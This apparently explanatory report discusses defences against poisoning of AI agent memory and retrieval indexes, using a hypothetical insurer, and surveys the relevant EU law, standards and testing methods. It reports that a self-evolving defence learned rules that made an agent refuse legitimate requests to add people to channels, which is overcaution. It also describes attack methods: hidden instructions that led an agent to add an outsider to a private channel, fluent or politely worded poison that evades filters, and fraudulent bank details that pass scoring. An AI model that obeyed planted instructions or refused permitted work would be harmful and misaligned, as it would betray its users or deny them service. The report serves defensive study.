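Checking notes before saving them works well against direct attacks because the harm is already visible in the note. It works less well against split attacks because it examines each piece separately. Favouring reliable sources at recall works better against split attacks than direct ones. A split attack needs all its pieces at once, so leaving one out can defeat it, but the single note in a direct attack usually gets through. Once the agent had recalled every piece of a split attack, the attack succeeded 83.6% of the time.

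Dormant notes are the hardest to stop because they have no effect until the triggering event. SmoothLLM checks the response, which is late enough to catch that effect, but its small changes to the input leave the meaning of a plain sentence intact. This may be why it did worse on these notes than either of the checks before saving. The combination let through about one attack in ten and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

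Filters for prompt injection miss many attacks on agent memory. PromptArmor, the best filter that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 84% of attacks that contained an explicit command or similar pattern and 43% of those that did not. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. When Torres and colleagues tested the same method, it caught 85% of bluntly worded attacks and 6% of polite ones. Karunanidhi's screening software caught 83% of hidden commands in a standard test but none of the 360 false memories. The text of a false memory need not differ visibly from that of a true one, as with fluent poison in document indexes.

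Asking a model to score a note's trustworthiness is also unreliable. Sunil and colleagues tested such a defence with two models. GPT-4o-mini gave every candidate note a low score, so the agent saved nothing. Gemini-2.0-Flash gave a perfect score to all 82 notes it saved, 54 of which were poisoned.

More detailed scoring can miss the most damaging notes. In one version of a defence called AM-Sentry, which Torres and colleagues propose, a model rates each note from 0 to 1 on four points, and a program combines them:

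usefulness = 0.6 × *future use* + 0.4 × *trust*

vulnerability = *type* × (1 − *origin*)

The program saves a note if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, so an instruction in that email scores 0.8 for vulnerability, and the program rejects it. Contact details have a type score of 0.1, so a fraudulent change of address scores 0.08 and passes the vulnerability test. It also passes the usefulness test if the model rates it essential for future work, even with a trust score of zero. Bank details would presumably pass too. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, this version still admitted at least 70% of the poison.

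A stricter version checks directly whether a note could redirect messages, leak information or permit an unauthorised action. It reduced the average share of notes admitted to 15% with three of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B still admitted 77%. A second check at recall cut the overall attack success rate to below 12% for those three models and to 20% for Llama. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, so a determined attacker who did might do better.

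Source labels are harder to use in a search than they look. Karunanidhi's software adds points to a note for its similarity to the question and for the trust level of its source. An untrusted note can still outrank one from the user if its advantage in similarity exceeds

0.7 × *weight of trust* / *weight of similarity*

where 0.7 is the difference between the two trust levels. At the product's default weights, 0.15 and 0.60, the limit is 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the limit to 0.54 and accuracy under attack to 47.5%, but it also shut out almost all untrusted material. In a test with no attack, where the correct information had arrived through an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%.

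Karunanidhi, whose company makes the software, suggests limiting the share of recalled notes that may come from untrusted sources. Nobody has tested such a limit on this system yet, but it avoids the choice between ignoring the label and excluding every outsider.

### A defence that learns the wrong lesson

Some defences keep their own memory. In Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a model reviews each finished session and, if the agent did something harmful, writes a security rule for later sessions. Noor and Jiang showed in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (November 2026) that an attacker can exploit this learning.

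They hid an instruction in material the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged the session harmful. But the rule SED wrote often treated adding people to channels as unsafe in general. In ten runs with the model Nemotron, the agent completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with all 50 without the poisoned session. It still did unrelated tasks, and it blocked the original attack in all 60 trials. An equivalent at the insurer would be a fraudulent change of bank details that taught the assistant to refuse all such changes, including legitimate ones.

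The attack causes lost service rather than a breach. It works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, and three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted it. Noor and Jiang also tried five ways of corrupting SED's judge, rules or searches directly, and all failed. But even without an attacker, SED sometimes judged a legitimate request harmful and learned a bad rule.

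Two remedies helped. Showing the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate request raised success on legitimate tasks from 52% to 82% in a separate set of runs. Testing each new rule on a set of legitimate requests, and narrowing it if it blocked them, raised success to 88%. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, the example helped more than the testing, raising success from 44% to 72%, while testing raised it to 60%. An organisation that uses such a defence should test each learned rule on ordinary work before enforcing it.

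### What an agent may save

Together, these results support restricting what enters memory and checking it again before the agent acts on it. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* recommends that the agent only propose notes and that a separate layer of software decide whether to save each one, for whom and for how long. If that layer rejects a note, the agent can still use the information for the rest of the session.

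The software needs rules that people have set. The insurer's might look like this:

| Note | May the assistant save it? | Confirmation | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handler's preferred layout | Yes, from the handler's own words | None | After a year without use |
| Progress of an open claim | Yes, with a link to the claim file | None | 90 days after the claim closes |
| A fact from an outsider's email | For that claim only, with the sender's name | The handler, before any action relies on it | With the claim |
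| Prices, limits and rules on cover | No, it looks them up each time | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Bank details and payment addresses | No, it uses the supplier register | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Medical details | No, they stay in the claim file | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| A lesson drawn from several claims | As a proposal only | The head of claims operations | Six months |

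*What should AI forget?* (2026) argues for deciding in advance what an assistant must not keep, rather than relying on later deletion. Such a ban also avoids the scoring problem in AM-Sentry, because the software doesn't have to judge whether a change of bank account is genuine if the assistant is never allowed to store one. The ban has to apply to the content of a note, because the model might file an account number under "progress of an open claim". A simple program can look for account numbers, but a reworded rule on cover is harder to recognise.

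### Labels and separation

Software should label each note with the channel its content came through. If the model writes the label, a persuasive email can influence the label as well as the note. The design in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the trust level in the platform's own records and checks it before the agent acts, so rewording a note in a summary cannot raise its trust level. Notes and other model-written text should take the lowest trust level among their sources.

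Labels can still be wrong. Karunanidhi cites work by Louck on ways to disguise an untrusted source, such as having a trusted tool repeat its claim or planting other documents that appear to confirm it. The promotional buttons that Microsoft found have a similar effect, because a company's words arrive as the user's own message. When a link fills in a prompt, the insurer's software should therefore treat that prompt as outside text and never let it write to memory without asking the user.

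Separating notes by user and task limits how far a bad one can spread. A note about one claim should be unavailable on another, even to the same handler, unless someone has approved it for general use. The search should apply these limits before it ranks anything, because a model that has read a note may reveal it even if told not to. *GateMem* (2026), a test of agents that share a memory between several people, found no method that was consistently useful and also prevented both unauthorised access and the recovery of deleted facts. Giving the model the whole history scored well on usefulness, but its failure rate on access or deletion sometimes exceeded 20%.

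### Confirming consequential notes

The assistant should ask staff for approval before saving any note that could change a payment, a recipient, a permission or the way it handles future claims. The request should show the note's exact text, its source and its effect. For example, it might show that an email from an unknown sender would change how the assistant handles all windscreen claims. If the assistant asked about every note, staff would soon approve the requests without reading them.

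Confirming each note when the assistant saves it does little against an attack split across several notes, since each one looks trivial. The insurer therefore also needs a check just before the assistant acts on the combined notes. For example, before the assistant drafts a payment, a program can compare the account number with the supplier register, regardless of what the memory contains. This check also guards against honest errors and notes saved before the rules existed.

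### Expiry and fresh checks

Some notes are true when the agent saves them but false later. Microsoft's article on the problem states the principle that "memory is useful context, not automatic authority". In its example, a manager mentions that a project is due on 15 December, and the agent remembers the date. The official schedule then moves to 18 November, but a week later the agent still gives the December date. The agent should remember the manager's preferred format but look up the date in the official system each time.

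Expiry dates reduce the damage from notes that nobody rechecks, but they offer only limited protection against an attack that stays dormant until a trigger occurs. A note that lasts 90 days will still be there for two or three month-end reports. When an attack has a regular trigger, checking the agent's action is more reliable than waiting for the note to expire.

### Inspection and deletion

Users should be able to see, correct and delete what an assistant remembers about them and their work. Microsoft advises people to look through their saved memories, remove any they don't recall creating, and consider clearing them all after clicking a suspicious link. Security teams can search email and chat for links that point to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

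*What should AI forget?* cites research that found differences between platforms in how people view, edit and delete what the assistant has kept, and uncertainty about what changes when a user tells it to forget something. The insurer should provide a proper deletion screen. Deleting a note should also delete the summaries and other copies made from it, which the insurer can find using the lineage records described earlier.

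Deleting a poisoned note works if someone can find it. When Gao and colleagues removed the poisoned notes from what the agent recalled, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses became correct, depending on the type of attack. Finding the note is harder, because a false note looks like any other. A bare list of 300 notes would not help a handler much. The list should give each note's source, the date the assistant saved it and the last response that used it. Any important answer should also appear with the notes the assistant used for it.

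### Who owns shared memory

A claims handler can manage notes that only their own sessions use. Shared notes need an owner with authority over the work they affect. At the insurer, that is the head of claims operations. The owner decides which kinds of note the assistant may share, approves lessons before they reach other staff, and can withdraw them.

The tightest controls should apply when a note moves from private to shared memory. MINJA works because the agent uses records of one user's questions as evidence when answering another user. Neither the person whose session produced a note nor the assistant itself should approve its wider use. The approver should see the cases behind the note, because a lesson may be sound if it was drawn from 40 claims but not if it was drawn from a single repairer's letter. The owner should also be able to restore the shared memory to an earlier date if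 poisoned notes get through.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* finds that few studies deal with access control, restoring earlier versions or secure deletion.

### What the controls cost

Almost everything an agent reads is harmless, so a defence's drawbacks in everyday use matter as much as its success against attacks. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. Bhowmik ran each setup three times, with 750 messages and 255 questions per run.

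A model that screened messages before the agent saved anything blocked 0.4% of them. A second defence, which checked each memory when the agent recalled it, withheld 2.2% of the memories it checked. Because each answer drew on ten memories, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An audit of 50 withheld memories found that only two had been withheld for good reason. Even so, neither defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Using all four defences together increased the amount of text the models processed by 4.5%.

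The recall check probably made so many mistakes because it was given only a short note, without the question or the original message. The drawbacks of checking source labels remain unknown. That check appeared to have none, but it never had anything to block because the conversations had no record of origin and the software assumed that every message came from the user.

On one of the five memory designs that Torres and colleagues tested, AM-Sentry also made the agent only slightly less useful with three of the four models. Its strictest settings lowered a score for matching the correct answer by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama, the defence blocked many legitimate notes and made the agent noticeably less useful. The team measured this on a simulated working week rather than a real inbox.

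The insurer should count withheld notes as well as wrong answers. In Bhowmik's audit, 26 of the 50 withheld memories were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. A handler could not tell that the other 23 answers were based on less evidence than they should have been.

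## What do laws and standards require?

Legal rules on AI data fit training data best, because legislators mostly had in mind a fixed dataset that a developer prepares before release. The EU's AI Act and data-protection law bind organisations directly. Technical standards, the security agencies' guidance and OWASP's lists are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Suppose the insurer sells policies in Germany and Spain as well as Britain, so EU law applies to its work there.

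### The EU AI Act

Most of the Act's data duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Providers of general-purpose models, which underlie most assistants, have separate duties.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, which gives the new dates.

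| Provision | Who must comply | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Govern training, validation and testing data | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make the system accurate, robust and resistant to attack, including poisoning | The same dates |
| Article 26(4) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the input data they control relevant and sufficiently representative | The same dates |
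| Article 53(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models | Publish a summary of training content | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 15, 26 and 53. It moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, but kept the quality requirements in Article 10.

Those requirements appear in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. Providers must have suitable practices covering the data's origin, cleaning and labelling, possible biases, and any gaps. For personal data, they must also consider why it was originally collected. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Article 10 does not require a named owner or a removal process. Article 17 partly addresses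 both by requiring a provider's quality management system to include procedures for data retention and set out staff responsibilities.

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The article's list of threats does not mention retrieval indexes or memories, but the general duty is broad enough to cover them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the list concentrates on tampering at particular points and is poorly suited to attacks that combine harmless-looking steps. The split attacks on agent memory, described earlier, combine steps in this way. The Omnibus lets a high-risk system satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting certain conditions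 in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

Article 26 is the closest match for retrieval and memory data. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or directly acquires and uses to produce an output, which fits a retrieved passage or a recalled note well. But the deployer's duty over this data is limited. An index could be relevant and representative overall, as the article requires, and still contain one forged price list.

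The public summary covers only the data a provider used to train its model. Under the Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and the largest web domains by amount of content, generally the top 10%. The 250 poisoned documents in the backdoor experiments could easily come from a site too small to list. Model providers must also tell companies that build on their models what type of data they used for training, where it came from and how they curated it. The insurer can request this information, although it may be quite general.

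### Is the insurer's assistant high-risk?

An insurer's assistant that summarises claims and drafts letters is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. For insurance, Annex III of the Act covers systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health cover. However, *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials suggested that such uses were feasible.

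If the insurer adapted the assistant to price health insurance, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of Articles 10 and 15. The original system's provider would have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent's memory can change its behaviour without anyone redesigning it, and the Act does not clearly address such changes. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. No regulator has yet confirmed this legal argument. When they wrote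 in April, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

### Does Article 10 cover an index or a memory?

On a narrow reading, the EU AI Act's rules on training data do not cover retrieval indexes or an agent's memory. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", which in a language model are its weights, and searching an index or recalling a note leaves the weights unchanged. *Regulating AI Agents* finds further support for this reading in Article 17, whose data-management duty covers operations carried out before a system goes on the market or into service, while most of an agent's memory accumulates afterwards.

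The broad reading relies on the law's purpose. Standard Intelligence's *Knowledge Base Governance*, part of a compliance guide, argues that providers must govern retrieved documents as well as training data because both shape a system's answers equally. Its companion page, *Embedding Knowledge Base Governance*, acknowledges that this is an "open legal question" but recommends applying Article 10 anyway. The Commission's plain-language summary of Article 10 also supports this reading, since it extends the requirements to "all datasets used in high-risk AI systems". But the summary is not legally binding, and it conflicts with paragraph 6 of the article, which applies the rules only to testing data when a provider develops a system without training a model.

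The narrow reading fits the text better, and other duties fill part of the gap it leaves. A provider that supplies a high-risk assistant with a ready-made index must still test the assistant on data that reflects the setting where people will use it, manage the risks the index creates, and meet Article 15. If the deployer fills the index, Article 26 applies. If anyone later fine-tunes a model on indexed documents or saved memories, those become training data under either reading.

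If the insurer's system were high-risk, its 40,000 transcripts would clearly count as training data. It is less clear whether the builder of such a system must also account for the model provider's pre-training data. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 10 can be read to include personal data used in pre-training, which would strengthen the builder's claim to information about it.

### Data-protection law

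The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain kept very similar rules after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers personal data in all three kinds of store, whether or not a system is high-risk. The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The insurer is the controller for the claims assistant.

**Purpose limitation.** An organisation may reuse personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one, unless it has consent or a specific law allows the new use. The insurer recorded its calls to settle disputes, so before training on them it has to consider how closely the two purposes are related, what customers would expect, how sensitive the calls are, the possible consequences and available safeguards. Many calls mention injuries, so the insurer also needs a further legal justification for using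 health data.

Indexing can raise the same question. In its 2025 guidance on RAG, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*, the conference of German data-protection authorities (DSK) advises controllers to check whether computing embeddings still serves a document's original purpose, because this opens the text to a new kind of search and to a language model. DSK also warns that a model may link personal data from the index with data from its training, without any sign of this in the answer.

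The Spanish authority, AEPD, recommends clear rules on what agents should remember for each purpose. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026) contrasts a single shared memory with one divided by purpose, case and user. At the insurer, if a customer mentions back pain during an injury claim, that remark should not reappear when someone prices the customer's renewal. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* calls this risk "purpose drift".

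**Accuracy.** Controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. DSK applies this to the index, where the controller must regularly check that documents are complete and up to date. It advises against using documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources. If a system draws on outside sources, the controller must verify that their use is lawful and their content is suitable and correct. DSK considers this usually impossible with a live web search. For personal data, these regulators expect something close to the admission review described earlier.

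The GDPR's accuracy rule covers only personal data. A repair company's bumper prices are not personal data, so the GDPR does not protect against a false price list. But if someone uses a security failure to alter a note about a customer without authorisation, that is a personal data breach. The insurer must report it to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

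**Storage limits and erasure.** Under the GDPR, a controller may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose of processing requires, though the regulation sets no fixed retention periods. People can request erasure in certain circumstances, and the controller must normally respond within a month. It may refuse if, for example, it needs the data for legal claims.

DSK considers a retrieval index relatively easy to manage because staff can find and delete individual entries, so ordinary deletion schedules work. This is too optimistic for some products, because Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered deleted embeddings. DSK also considers people's rights over data inside language models largely unresolved in practice, and says that adding retrieval to an unlawfully trained model does not make its training lawful.

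The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. An organisation that deploys someone else's model may have to assess whether the provider trained it lawfully. In serious cases, a regulator can order the deletion of the training dataset or even the model.

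The AEPD advises designers to build access, correction and erasure into agent memory from the start, and it treats activity logs as a second memory. If several departments use the same model, its logs may contain prompts about the same person from each of them, and an outside supplier may hold those logs. Logs help investigators trace poisoning, but the insurer also needs to set a retention period for them.

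### What the standards add

A company can hire an accredited body to certify its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals more closely with data quality for analytics and machine learning. In the United States, NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and a profile that adapts it to generative AI. ETSI, a European standards body, has a baseline for AI security, EN 304 223, which developed from a British code of practice.

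| Text | Owners | Review before use | Removal | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requires defined responsibilities for AI | Controls for acquiring and preparing data, its quality and its provenance | Guidance on recording retention and disposal policies | Yes, for the management system |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Part 5 covers oversight of data quality by an organisation's leaders | Quality measures and processes, with requirements in Part 3 | Part 3 includes decommissioning data | Assessors can check Part 3, but there is no equivalent of the ISO/IEC 42001 scheme |
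| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Recommends documented roles and an inventory of systems | Suggests checking provenance, and reassessing risk after fine-tuning or adding retrieval | Recommends plans for retiring AI systems safely | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Defines a "data custodian" who controls permissions and integrity | Requires checks on data and records of where public training data came from | Requires secure disposal of data and models | Assessors can test against it, but ETSI issues no certificates |

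ETSI's data custodian has more authority than the technical custodian described earlier, and the insurer's scheme would split the role between the owner and the steward. None of the four texts requires a separate owner for each index or shared memory. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a working management system for the activities the certificate covers. A buyer should check that these include the relevant assistant, and should not take the certificate as proof that the assistant's documents are sound.

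An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not establish compliance with the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues explain that the standard mainly covers risks to the organisation, whereas the Act protects people outside it. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for the Act. Once the Commission accepts one and publishes its reference, providers that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The draft on dataset quality and governance, prEN 18284, had not reached public consultation in early 2026, though the standards bodies aimed to finish the set by the end of the year. Nannini and colleagues also found no published mapping between the overlapping cybersecurity texts from ISO, ETSI and the AI Act programme, so a company that follows several must work out for itself how they correspond.

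### Contracts

A contract can prohibit a use that the law would otherwise allow. For example, EU copyright law has an exception that lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not reserved that right. A licence can also forbid this commercial mining, because the EU rule that overrides contrary contract terms protects only research organisations and a few other groups. The law is unsettled on how far the exception covers an index that stores passages and supplies them to a model for years.

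Besides giving separate permission for indexing and agent memory, as Mayer Brown's warning implies, the contract for the insurer's guide to used-car values should set how long an agent may keep facts from it. It should also state whether the insurer may:

- show passages from the guide to a model run by an outside company
- fine-tune a model on it
- combine it with other suppliers' data
- keep embeddings, summaries and trained models after the licence ends

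Overlooking the last item can be expensive. If the licence ends in June and requires the insurer to destroy all copies and anything derived from them, the insurer can remove the guide from its index within days but may have to retrain a model. Keeping the guide out of training is safer unless the seller agrees in writing that the insurer may keep the resulting model.

Contracts also control where the insurer's own data goes. When a supplier processes personal data on the insurer's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract under which the supplier follows only the insurer's documented instructions and deletes or returns the data when the service ends. AEPD points out that an agent may call many outside services, each with its own terms, and that users may not notice what data the agent sends to these services. The insurer should therefore approve each tool's terms before connecting it, and block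 any tool whose terms allow training on the data it receives.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act also requires the system's provider and any supplier of a model, tool or component to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

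### Coverage by type of data

| Source of the duty | Training data | Retrieval index | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 (high-risk) | Yes, though its reach into the model provider's data is disputed | Disputed, and probably not beyond testing data | Disputed, and probably not beyond testing data |
| AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk) | Yes, poisoning is listed | Through the general duty to resist attack | Through the general duty to resist attack |
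| AI Act, Article 26(4) (high-risk) | No | Yes, where the deployer controls the content | Probably, where the deployer controls the content |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes, in summary form for general-purpose models | No | No |
| GDPR | Personal data only, and erasure from weights is unresolved | Personal data only | Personal data only, including logs |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if within the certified scope | Yes, if within the certified scope | Yes, if within the certified scope, but with no specific rules |
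| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Yes | By extension | By extension |
| NIST framework and profile | Yes, voluntarily | Partly, through reassessment when adding retrieval | Only through general risk management |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, with specific rules on public data | Through general rules on data and inputs | Through general rules on data and inputs |
| Contracts | As agreed | As agreed, though older contracts may not mention indexing | As agreed, though few older contracts are likely to mention it |

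## How can the combination be tested, and how much of it is enough?

An organisation can meet every legal duty and still not know whether a false price list would reach its staff. To find out, it has to test its filters, reviewers and removal process together. It then has to decide how much of that system is worth paying for.

### Why several filters can fail together

Suppose the insurer runs three filters on every incoming document, and each misses 20% of the poisoned ones. If their errors are independent, a document that fools one filter is no more likely than any other to fool the next. The share that gets past all three is then

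0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that all three filters look for odd text and all miss the same 20% of documents, the fluently written ones. The combination then still lets 20% through. An attacker who knows this will write only fluent documents, and nearly all of them will get through. The 20% miss rate was an average over the mixture of attacks in a test, but a real attacker chooses the mixture.

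Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how independent real checks are, using 560 actions that software should stop an AI agent from taking. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% by itself. Combined with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

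In Yang's tests, a check's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of cases by itself, yet caught a few that the judges had missed. The tests covered agents' actions rather than documents, and no attacker adapted to the checks. On a set of cases from outside the project, the rules missed 52.9%.

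*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests a combined defence against a standard attack and a version adapted to evade it. The defence screens each document on arrival, ranks retrieved passages by trust, and takes a vote among models from three companies. It cut the success rate of the standard PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. When the researchers stopped copying the target question into each poisoned document and gave the documents ordinary titles, all 500 passed the first screen. This adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it.

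The two remaining layers relied on the retrieved passages. The ranking favoured passages that agreed with one another, which helped the poisoned ones. When the models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted passage, which by then was the clean one, and had the models vote again. Using models from three companies did not make their errors independent, because all three read the same text. When every passage was poisoned, the models agreed almost unanimously and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

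On a second question set, HotpotQA, the defence made almost no difference to the adapted attack. Combining defences does help in general, though. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which combined defences did better than single ones but left some risk.

### Checks that do not depend on the wording

Governance adds checks on who sent a document, whether that person has authority over its subject, and whether an independent record agrees. Fluent writing does not help an attacker pass these checks. In He's experiment with building rules, the list of approved documents was the most effective layer.

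Suppose a content filter misses 20% of poisoned documents and an origin check misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 2% get through both. But if an attacker takes over a repairer's email account, the origin check passes every document from it, leaving only the content filter. A check on authority limits the damage, because the account can change that repairer's prices but not the insurer's inspection rules. A dishonest employee who is responsible for those rules would pass both the origin and authority checks.

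Comparing sources can catch some false figures from trusted authors. *RAGShield* (2026) describes a method for government documents that, with *k* sources for a figure, tolerates up to

⌊(*k* − 1) / 2⌋

compromised ones, where the brackets mean rounding down. Five sources can therefore include two bad ones. The insurer might find several independent records of a policy limit, but a repairer's new price has only one source, so the method tolerates no compromise there. The paper also multiplies the chances of evading its separate checks, which is valid only if they fail independently. An employee who can edit several sources breaks that assumption.

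Origin checks can also miss changes in how a system selects content. He cites work by Fei and colleagues on agent memories stored as graphs of linked records, where an untrusted change to the links can determine which records the agent recalls, even if each recalled record has a sound origin.

### Measuring the programme

Four measures cover much of the governance side:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
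|---|---|---|
| Content with a current owner | Items whose named owner still holds the post and accepts the role, divided by all items | The register may name people who have left |
| Content past its review date | Overdue items, divided by all items | Owners can extend dates without checking anything |
| Time from report to withdrawal | From the first report until no search, cached answer or memory returns the item | An average can hide a few very slow cases |
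| Exposure | Relevant questions per day × chance of retrieval × days until removal | Two of the three numbers are usually estimates |

If 9,000 of the insurer's 60,000 documents have no owner, the other 85% have one. The insurer should also weight this figure by how often its answers use each document, because the 9,000 without owners might supply 2% of the passages in those answers or 30%.

Exposure estimates how many answers a bad document can affect. Suppose staff ask 400 questions a day about bumper repairs, and the system retrieves a false rule for 30% of them. If the rule stays in the index for 14 days:

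400 × 0.3 × 14 = 1,680 affected answers

If the insurer removes it in two days:

400 × 0.3 × 2 = 240 affected answers

An affected answer is one the model gave after receiving the false rule, and some affected answers will still be correct. If the model adopts the false rule 52.1% of the time, the rate Korn measured for plain false passages, the insurer would give about 875 wrong answers in the first case and about 125 in the second.

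The count of days starts when the rule enters the index, so it includes the time before anyone notices the rule. If staff take 12 days to notice it and the steward takes two more to remove it, halving the removal time prevents only 120 affected answers. The insurer should therefore record when each bad item entered the index as well as when someone reported it.

The formula also shows how technical defences and governance work together. A filter that cuts the chance of retrieval from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the 14-day exposure to 560. Combined with removal in two days, it reduces exposure to 80. In practice the gain may be smaller, because when fewer people see the false rule, it may take longer for someone to report it.

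### Testing with harmless documents

The insurer can test admission by sending marked documents through its ordinary process. It might make up a repairer and a car part, then submit prices for the part by email, through a shared folder and from an employee's account. Each document should carry a unique code so that the testers can find every copy. Some should be fluent and others clumsy, and some should come from accounts with permission to submit prices. Reviewers should not know which documents are tests.

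The test should also include sound documents, so that the insurer can count how many it wrongly holds back. Testers must keep every marked document out of real training runs and remove them all after the test.

A process that stops all 30 test documents could still have a true miss rate of almost 10% for documents of that kind, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the insurer would need to test about 300 documents without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of document that the testers thought to write.

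### Withdrawal drills and ownership audits

A withdrawal drill starts when a staff member reports a marked document. It ends when testers can no longer find the document in search results, cached answers, the assistant's memory or a restored backup. Some drills should be unannounced and held while the document's owner is on holiday. Recording the time of each handover shows whether the delay comes from reaching someone with authority or from cleaning the index.

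A successful drill shows that the insurer can remove a document once someone has reported it, but not that staff would notice a real false rule. Searching for the code makes the copies unusually easy to find, so testers should plant at least one reworded summary without the code.

An ownership auditor picks 100 documents that have a named owner and contacts those people. If the owners of 20 documents have left or deny responsibility, the insurer's 85% falls to about 68%. The auditor should also ask each owner when they last checked the document and how they would withdraw it. An owner who answers well may still have approved something false.

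### Attackers who know the defences

Xu and colleagues recommend testing each control against an attacker who knows everything about it except secrets such as passwords and keys. For the insurer, this means giving testers the filter's rules and the list of trusted senders, and letting them revise a document after each rejection. Xu and colleagues also ask researchers to report the attacker's access and budget, the defence's effect on ordinary answers, the delay it adds and the uncertainty in the results.

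Testing against adaptive attackers can change the verdict on a defence. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a detector that caught every attack, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, in a test without adaptive attackers. It also cites attacks in which people with full knowledge of a system made document detectors miss up to about 96% of the poison. Some defences do better, and *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports that attackers who substituted synonyms to avoid detection succeeded against its own defence 12% of the time.

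A defence can cause new wrong answers while preventing others, so testers also need to compare answers with the defence on and off, both with and without poison. Dahal and Xiong (2026) did this for several defences in *Prevented is Not Protected*. In one test of 100 questions, the existing defence TrustRAG appeared to prevent 20 false answers and introduce 20 new ones. The researchers had counted an answer as false if it contained the attacker's false claim. When they read the answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the new failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

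In the same comparison, telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61%, as judged by another model. The comparison used a small open model, Llama-3-8B, so the insurer would need to repeat it on its own system before adding or rejecting such an instruction.

### Three levels of programme

How much governance a system needs depends on who can write to its data, who relies on its answers and what it can do. The first three rows below set the level, and the last two suggest what each level requires.

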